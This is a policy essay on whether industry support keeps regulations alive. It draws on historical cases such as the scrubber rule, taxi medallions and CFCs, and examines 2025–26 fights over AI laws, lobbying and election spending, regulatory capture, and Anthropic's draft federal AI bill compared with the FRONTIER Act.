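President Carter signed amendments to the Clean Air Act on August 7, 1977, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). The amendments required new plants to cut sulphur emissions with the best available technology. In practice, even plants that burned cleaner coal needed a scrubber, a large and expensive device that removes sulphur from the smoke. A utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from far away.

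In their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how environmental groups and eastern coal producers came to support the same rule requiring scrubbers, although washing the coal before burning it would have been cheaper. Environmental groups wanted strict technology, and the coal producers wanted to keep their customers. The utilities, which had to pay for the scrubbers, opposed the rule. Smith and Randle note in a reply to Ackerman and Hassler that environmentalists and utilities both sued when the EPA issued its standard in 1979, the environmentalists because they thought it too weak. A federal appeals court upheld the standard in 1981.

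The rule exempted existing plants. *Political Pollution*, Reason's review of the book, explains that this gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty plants running instead of building clean ones. Some of the changes the rule caused in companies' behavior were therefore for the worse.

In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let utilities trade emission permits. It also dropped the requirement that each new plant remove a set percentage of its sulphur. Eastern coal interests won extra permits for utilities that installed scrubbers, but they couldn't save the original requirement. This case is a weak test of whether incumbents protect rules that bind them, because the requirement's main industry supporters sold coal and it bound their customers. In AI, their position would be closer to that of a company that sells model audits than to Anthropic's.

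### Taxis after Uber

New York has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi needs a transferable licence called a medallion, and the New York City Council counted 13,587 medallions in 2019. The city sold medallions to raise money, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025), so it too gained when their price was high.

Uber and its competitors could operate without getting the limit repealed because their cars counted as hired cars booked in advance, which needed a different licence that was much easier to get. Taxis' share of all taxi, Uber and Lyft trips fell from 84 percent in April 2015 to 65 percent a year later, according to Business Insider's *Uber and Lyft are demolishing New York City taxi drivers*. Taxi rides fell from 13 million in January 2013 to 6.7 million in January 2019.

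The most expensive type of medallion sold for an average of $1.16 million in March 2014. In November 2019 the average for all types was $164,518. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and Uber was not the only cause of the fall in prices. Nearly everyone in the industry interviewed for a New York Times investigation, quoted by Donnelly, blamed reckless lending and thought that prices would have collapsed even without ride-hailing. But the number of taxi rides also fell by half, which reckless lending can't explain.

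The medallion system is still law. In May 2026 the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission announced a patriotic design for the metal badge in *TLC Unveils New, Celebratory Medallion to Mark the United States’ 250th Anniversary* (2026). The price of a medallion had recovered only to about $115,000 by October 2025 (AutoMarketplace, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, 2025). The law the owners supported survived, but it no longer protected them from their main competitors.

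The city later extended its limits to app-based cars, pausing most new licences for them in August 2018. The taxi commission was still reviewing the pause in February 2026. By then many medallion owners had already lost their savings.

### Whether support made the difference

Trucking regulation lasted 45 years and airline regulation 40, but laws often last that long without much help from companies. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik cites a study of federal spending programmes that found a 1 percent chance of termination in each of a programme's first ten years, and a lower risk after that. Even if the risk stayed at 1 percent, a programme would have a 67 percent chance of lasting 40 years (0.99 to the fortieth power). Regulations may be more fragile than spending programmes, but the companies' support clearly isn't needed to explain most of the survival of the trucking and airline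 rules.

The study also found a 4 to 5 percent yearly chance that a new programme would end or change substantially. At that rate, between a third and two fifths would do so within ten years. A rule that keeps its original content for a decade is therefore better evidence that its defenders were effective than a rule that has merely not been repealed.

Well-known cases are also a poor sample. Historians write about truckers because they lost a famous fight and about DuPont because it made a surprising choice. They rarely write about an industry that quietly blocked a repeal bill in committee, or about a rule that ended because its industry supporters lost interest. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's similar complaint that research on how policies build their own support has concentrated on policies that succeeded in building it.

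An industry may also support a regulation, or at least accept it, because it expects the regulation to last. DuPont changed its position after its environmental manager concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. Doctors did much the same in 1965, after losing their fight against Medicare. President Johnson put the leaders of the American Medical Association in front of reporters, and one of them said they had "every intention of obeying the new law." In such cases, an observer could mistake the industry's acceptance for the reason the regulation lasted.

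The ozone treaty allows a better comparison, because governments also used it to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its makers had no profitable substitute ready, and they and American farmers fought the ban. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for strawberries and other crops for about another decade. CFCs and methyl bromide were restricted by the same governments under the same treaty for the same kind of damage, but the industry's interests differed. The comparison is imperfect because some farmers lacked a good alternative, but it suggests that industry support made the CFC phase-out faster and more complete. It does not suggest that the treaty would have collapsed without that support, because governments eventually phased out most uses of methyl bromide too.

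### Which case is closest to AI

The CFC industry most closely resembles frontier AI in its number of leading companies and its foreign competition. Thirteen producers founded the joint testing programmes, and a handful of them led the market, much as five to ten companies lead frontier AI in the United States. DuPont also faced strong European rivals, which gained when restrictions applied only to American companies. The United States had about as few airlines, but the law kept foreign carriers off domestic routes. Taxi companies had no foreign competition until an app could run the same business in any city.

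The AI industry changes at a pace closer to that of taxis than of chemicals. Chemical companies needed years to bring a CFC substitute to market, while New York's taxis lost 19 percentage points of market share in twelve months. Anthropic's reported sevenfold growth in 2026 suggests that AI companies' positions can shift at least as fast as the taxis' did.

DuPont is the closest parallel overall, but it had two advantages that AI companies lack. CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol phased out, were no longer making it much money, and the treaty created demand for the more expensive substitutes it could sell instead. A limit on frontier models would restrict the product that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on. An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if it had a safer kind of model that customers wouldn't pay for until the law removed the alternatives.

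The treaty also dealt with foreign competitors by binding the European producers and restricting trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join. No such agreement covers AI. If American developers defended a licensing law that applied only in the United States, they could still lose customers to a Chinese open-weight model without any change to the law, as the medallion owners lost riders to Uber.

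## Which AI rules have survived attack, and who defended them

AI rules are much newer than the trucking or taxi laws, but opponents have already tried to revoke, override, weaken or postpone several of them. These attempts test the premise that support from large companies makes rules last. The table covers six made since January 2025.

| Attack | Main attackers | Main defenders | Result | Large AI developers |
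|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of President Biden's AI order, January 2025 | President Trump | Nobody with the power to stop it | The order ended at once | Absent |
| Proposed moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | House Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz, large technology companies | State officials, child-safety groups, safety advocates | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Mostly attacking; Anthropic defended |
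| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | The Trump administration | State governments | The frontier laws still stand | Divided |
| Rewriting of New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Industry groups and investors | The bill's sponsors, safety advocates | A weaker law | Backed the weaker version |
| Campaign against Colorado's AI discrimination law, 2024–26 | Businesses, the state's governor | Consumer and labour groups | Postponed, then repealed | Not among the defenders |
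| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025–26 | The European Commission, European and American companies | Civil-society groups | High-risk duties postponed | Mostly attacking |

### President Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, and he didn't need a vote in Congress to do it.

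No large developer appears to have campaigned to save the order and its compulsory reporting rules. Some had defended the milder US AI Safety Institute, which tested models only when their developers agreed. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to make the institute permanent. Congress didn't, but the institute survived under a new name. Even heavy lobbying probably wouldn't have saved the order, because Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal it.

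### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the provision. Anthropic was the exception among frontier developers, as its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the provision.

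State officials had more influence. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and so did 17 Republican governors, whose party controlled the Senate. Child-safety groups, which have their own reasons for wanting AI rules regardless of what AI companies support, objected that the ban would disable state protections while Congress had passed few of its own. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that within months one of these groups, Common Sense Media, was pushing a California ballot measure on AI and children.

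Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was probably the most important person. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exemptions, backed out of the deal a day later, and proposed removing the ban. The Senate accepted her amendment on July 1.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had clearly lost. The whole bill passed only when the vice president broke a tie, so Republican leaders could lose no more than three of their own senators over AI. A few Republicans who listened to their governors and to parents could therefore defeat the ban, and Anthropic's opposition helped at most a little. Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds, backed Blackburn's campaign for governor, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political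 group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported, but only long after the vote.

Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains why such bans are hard to pass. Everyone accepts that a ban needs exemptions for areas like child safety, but Democrats want more, and each added exemption probably loses Republican votes. The article also argues that safety advocates would be foolish to trade away other groups' state laws for a federal frontier law, because they will need those groups in later fights.

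### The executive order and its task force

House leaders then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law, so he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

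Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* attributed the order to David Sacks and expected one last push for preemption in 2026. Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* pointed out that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In March, the White House followed the order with a policy framework focused on preempting state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

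Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed the company in court (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a Statement of Interest, which lets the government argue its view in somebody else's case. As of August 20, the judge had not decided whether to suspend the ban.

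Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024. His company's suit against Minnesota suggests that a developer's general support for AI safety laws doesn't extend to a rule that restricts one of its own products.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. Businesses and the governor complained about it, and the legislature postponed it in 2025. By July 2026 Colorado had repealed the law, yet a federal proposal still singled it out, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

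Colorado's law, which had no frontier developers behind it, died, while the laws that OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed survived. This could be evidence that company support makes restrictions last, but the number of opponents could explain the difference on its own. Colorado's law affected thousands of ordinary employers and lenders, who had a reason to fight it, while the frontier laws put their heavier duties on a handful of very rich companies.

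The companies may also have helped the frontier laws by not challenging them in court. xAI's suit shows how a developer can attack a law it dislikes, and no frontier developer appears to have brought a similar suit against California's SB 53. The lack of a challenge benefits the law, although a company may tolerate a rule that costs it little without being willing to spend anything on defending it.

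States can also take AI companies to court without relying on AI laws. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. By November the Justice Department had announced a second task force, to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department was now responsible both for challenging state AI laws and for policing AI misuse.

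### How RAISE survived

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it. That autumn, Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* described an industry campaign to kill the bill. Trump's executive order, issued while Hochul was still deciding, added a threat of federal lawsuits.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In exchange for her signature, the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

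OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the milder version may have made it easier for Hochul to sign, but there is little sign that either company defended the stricter text while it was under attack. The bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, defended it alongside safety advocates.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's duties for high-risk AI should have started on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. European executives had asked for a pause that summer, and American technology companies also wanted lighter rules. Civil-society groups protested that the Commission was weakening a law before trying it.

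The Commission got its delay six days before the deadline, when the Digital Omnibus, the amending law, took effect on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, which are broad and expensive and fall on many companies that make or use AI applications, much as Colorado's did. It left the main duties for general-purpose models in force, although large developers had fought those too. It also added a narrow ban on nudification apps to protect women and children, after an international outcry over fake nudes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

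No large developer clearly saved a rule in any of these six fights. Anthropic helped oppose the moratorium, and its support for the state laws may have discouraged some attacks. State officials did more because they had votes, access to the courts and allies in both parties.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million.

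Meta spent more on lobbying than any of the others, about $19 million in nine months. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) says Meta reported $5.99 million for the second quarter, 15 percent less than for the first. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives a figure of $5.9 million for the third quarter.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The group puts the rise from the second quarter at 23 percent, which implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million. Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million, so the two counts probably include different filings, though both show a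 steep rise.

These sums paid for lobbying on more than safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had also lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts. The reports leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote the frontier laws, and they miss some of the industry's influence in Washington. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Four days after the aides returned, two members of Congress published the draft Great American AI Act, with its preemption clause. The companies got to know some of the people who would work on it, though a 269-page draft can't have been the product of one trip.

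### Two networks of election money

Much larger sums went to elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings.

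The network announced a much larger total than it disclosed. In April 2026 it claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July its three super PACs had raised $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker. The network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the filings don't show how much it had in total. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

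Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs for each party, is on the other side. Its aims include opposing preemption unless Congress passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). By the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), up to a quarter of it from Anthropic.

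In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. The company said the group could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because using Anthropic's money for policy work lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei also gave $1 million himself, without that condition.

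Anthropic put about ten times as much money into Public First Action as into federal lobbying in the first half of the year. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will pay to defend AI rules. But Anthropic's commitment has limits, since its draft bill would have overridden state laws.

By November 6, super PACs that favoured stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage. The first figure includes spending by groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Some of those groups campaigned against AI companies in general, including Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," which was untrue of election spending.

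### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from FEC records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries that year.

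Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but RAISE remained law. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished a legislator for writing an AI law, which might frighten others. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money replaced one supporter of regulation with another. The side with more money lost, though the field was crowded and the race involved many other issues.

Sledge suggests that this one race persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

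### What the midterms tested

Leading the Future had copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC with a reputation for ending political careers. Fairshake earned part of that reputation by backing safe candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates won their primaries, but this is weak evidence of influence if most of them would have won anyway.

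The network spent $4.8 million, by Stan's figure, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That was the most it spent on any competitive race, but Graham lost in November to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive races that the network entered and lost, while *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only this one. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

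The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and had Public First's support. He can now vote on whether Congress should override the California law he wrote.

A candidate's party evidently mattered more than which AI network paid for the advertisements, so the results don't show that voters rejected the AI industry. Voters rejected Republicans almost everywhere, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's candidates all favoured AI safeguards, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

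The advertisements often avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. A group in Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another AI-funded advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." The votes of people who saw these advertisements can hardly be read as a verdict on preemption.

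Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim still thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, whereas The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI. Neither view implies much public enthusiasm for disclosure laws, since someone who dislikes a data centre because of electricity bills may never have heard of SB 53.

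The election may affect the survival of AI rules mostly by changing what legislators fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about industry super PACs now, and companies to tone down their opposition. If that happens, voters will have given the rules protection that no developer's lobbyists had managed to secure. That protection could fade if the public loses interest or other issues decide the next election.

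### How much a year of survival proves

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three frontier laws. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, so by early December 2026 it had survived a little over 14 months.

Suppose the law had a 20 percent chance each year of repeal or federal override. It would have had about a 77 percent chance of surviving this long (0.8 to the power of 1.18). If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the chance would be about 98 percent, which is only about 1.3 times as high. Over 30 years, the law would have about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving at the higher risk and about a 55 percent chance at the lower.

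Frontier AI law has survived attacks, so its record is slightly better evidence of whether it will last than its age alone would be. But nobody has yet tried to repeal a frontier law after years of heavy compliance costs, or after a company that once endorsed it decided it was helping a competitor.

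## How capture can leave a rule standing but empty

A company that dislikes a safety law may do better to weaken its duties and leave it in place than to seek its repeal, because a new definition usually attracts less news coverage than a repeal. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, which they define as organised companies making a regulation less demanding than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Companies can do this when officials write, apply or enforce the rule.

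Stigler described nearly the opposite case, in which American truckers and airlines wanted strict rules because those rules kept newcomers out. Such an entry barrier still restricts somebody, whereas a corroded rule may restrict nobody, however long it lasts. Repealing an entry barrier lets competitors in, but repealing a corroded safety law would complete the weakening that the companies began.

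A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then has nothing new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Most diluted disclosure laws are probably examples of weak capture, since a published safety plan has some value even if the company wrote it to suit itself.

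### How companies can weaken a duty

A company can easily weaken a legal duty if it gets to define the key term. Suppose a law tells developers to withhold any model that gives "significant" help in making a biological weapon, and lets each developer decide what is significant. In one company's tests, 10 of 100 untrained volunteers complete a difficult laboratory step with a search engine, and 18 do so with the model. The company has defined significant help as a doubling of the success rate, so it releases the model. A year later, 25 volunteers succeed with the next model. The company now argues that volunteers are a poor guide to real attackers and raises the threshold to a tripling. It publishes every document on time and breaks no law. It might be right about the volunteers, which makes it harder for a regulator to object.

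The regulator would need its own experts to object, because AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. The same former staffer compared arguing with the companies over technical details to arguing with the military about the military's own statistics. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said some government posts exist only if somebody outside government pays for them, and companies can offer to pay. Legislators may also depend on companies for help drafting bills. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to know what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. Such help can improve a law, but it is risky if nobody else involved can tell what a clause would do.

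Outside evaluators could supply the missing expertise, but the developer often chooses and pays them. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $3 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and either satisfies the law. A developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous may buy the thorough one. But if four of five developers choose the cheaper one, the thorough evaluator has only one client to cover its costs and may close before it can test that client's next model.

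A law can also give the government a strong power that it can almost never use. If officials may act only when one incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, they can't act against a model that helps criminals carry out 10,000 attacks costing $300,000 each, even though those attacks would cost $3 billion in total.

Preemption can turn a weak rule into a ceiling. Suppose that people could score the strictness of AI laws, with F for the federal law and S for the state law. If the federal law is only a minimum, a developer faces whichever law is stricter:

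strictness = max(F, S)

If federal law overrides state law, the developer has to meet only the federal standard. Suppose California's law scores 5 for strictness and Congress passes one that scores 3. A federal law that only set a minimum would change nothing in California, but one that overrides state law lowers the strictness there to 3. The public could then be worse off than if Congress had done nothing. If industry influence produced the law, that outcome would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of strong capture. People in other states could lose protection too, because a developer that makes a model safer for California will probably sell the same model everywhere.

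A federal ceiling also makes the weak rule last longer. State legislatures lose the power to go further, so only Congress can tighten the law, and the companies have a strong incentive to persuade Congress not to. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have set a very low ceiling, since it offered a voluntary partnership in return for protection from state laws.

### Seventeen interviews

Two studies have tried to map how AI companies influence policy. In the earlier one, Kevin Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI. Two members of the research team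 then independently sorted the answers into categories.

Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up as important in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought companies weren't trying to create such barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone now reportedly takes in $65 billion a year.

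Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about their influence. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring a policy captured while legislators are still debating it. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, so lobbying for a bad law does not count as capture if it fails.

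The table may have influenced the answers, because people are more likely to mention something they have just read. The researchers also found some interviewees through people they knew. The study is still useful as a record of what well-placed outsiders feared, mainly weak rules, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law.

### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

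The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for articles from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters articles, narrowed those to 181 by title, and sampled from the remainder. Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw.

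The readers often disagreed at first, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 249 instances and found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles. Half of all the articles contained a story that justified the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

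The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters sample, or about two articles. The researchers' collection was bound to contain more because it came from a forum whose members had gathered articles about capture. But the Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare, since most private meetings never become news. In 13 of Wei's 17 interviews, or 76 percent, experts identified advocacy as important. The Reuters and interview figures measure what journalists report and what experts notice, not how much lobbying changes a law.

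Some of the categories are also very broad. One of the most common mechanisms was companies ignoring existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Ignoring a law can make it ineffective, but it doesn't require influence over the people who wrote it, so it wouldn't count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Another mechanism is a government "adopting industry framing." A minister who says that regulation slows innovation might fall into this category even if the minister had believed it for twenty years.

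Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency but state that their study does not measure its extent or causes. Neither study could establish causes, because a politician who meets a lobbyist and then weakens a bill may have planned to do so anyway. Researchers would learn more by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the dates of the meetings, or by comparing similar bills that companies fought in some states and ignored in others.

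### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a small number of congressional offices. The draft gave the public an unusually close look at what the company wanted. Companies usually describe their preferences in speeches and position papers, but to write statutory language, Anthropic had to decide who could stop a model and on what evidence.

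Critics compared it with a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. The two had published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, describes FRONTIER as the result of that draft.

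FRONTIER has six sponsors, three from each party, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. If FRONTIER doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It is unclear which frontier developers, if any, support it. Anthropic was circulating its own text about two months after FRONTIER appeared, which suggests that it wanted something different.

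| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves and register | Need a federal licence |
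| Updating the standards | Commerce has no power to set them | Commerce licenses and oversees evaluators |
| State laws | Overrides state frontier laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

### The threshold

*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, gives the draft's threshold, which some critics thought was too high. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law and that the threshold would not protect a company from liability, though he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.

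Cimino was right about where the figures came from, but California uses them for another purpose. Under SB 53, they define the risks that a developer must assess and plan for, and the state has no power to block a model. In Anthropic's draft, the figures also determine when the government may intervene. It is reasonable to require plans only for very large disasters, since planning for every small accident would be expensive. But if officials may intervene only when they foresee a disaster that large, they can't act to prevent smaller ones.

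However, FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk with the same two figures and also ties its emergency power to them, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Mowshowitz calls the threshold a compromise from a time when industry had more political power. Safety advocates had always wanted a lower one, and he thinks the year's incidents have put them in a position to get it.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

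Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

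The ban on payment by result would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year. Suppose an evaluator makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. A report that angers the client could cost the evaluator $5 million, even though its fee for this year's work is safe.

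Illinois also lets the developer hire and pay its auditor, so Anthropic didn't invent this arrangement. FRONTIER would add a federal licence for evaluators. An evaluator that overlooked a serious danger could then lose its licence and all its clients, which it may fear more than losing a single client. PolicyRisk reports that the bill would require continuing assessment by a licensed body only for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion. A challenger with revenue of $1 billion would avoid that cost, so the bill would do little to protect the largest developers from smaller competitors.

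*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* (2026) argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would grant licences. If Congress gave that office ten employees, and they had hundreds of pages of technical evidence to read, the office might approve nearly every applicant. FRONTIER's text, too, could then stay unchanged while the law restricted almost no one.

FRONTIER's penalties would be harder to ignore than the states' fines. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost a company $365 million, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's reported revenue. New York or Illinois can fine a company at most $3 million for a repeated violation.

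### A court order before a block

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called in June for a government power to block dangerous models. The October draft turned this power into a right to petition a federal court. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, so one with no training in machine learning could overrule both on a technical point.

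The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His objection may be a little unfair, because the department's whole case would be about that harm. But wording matters in close cases, and the draft's wording favours the developer.

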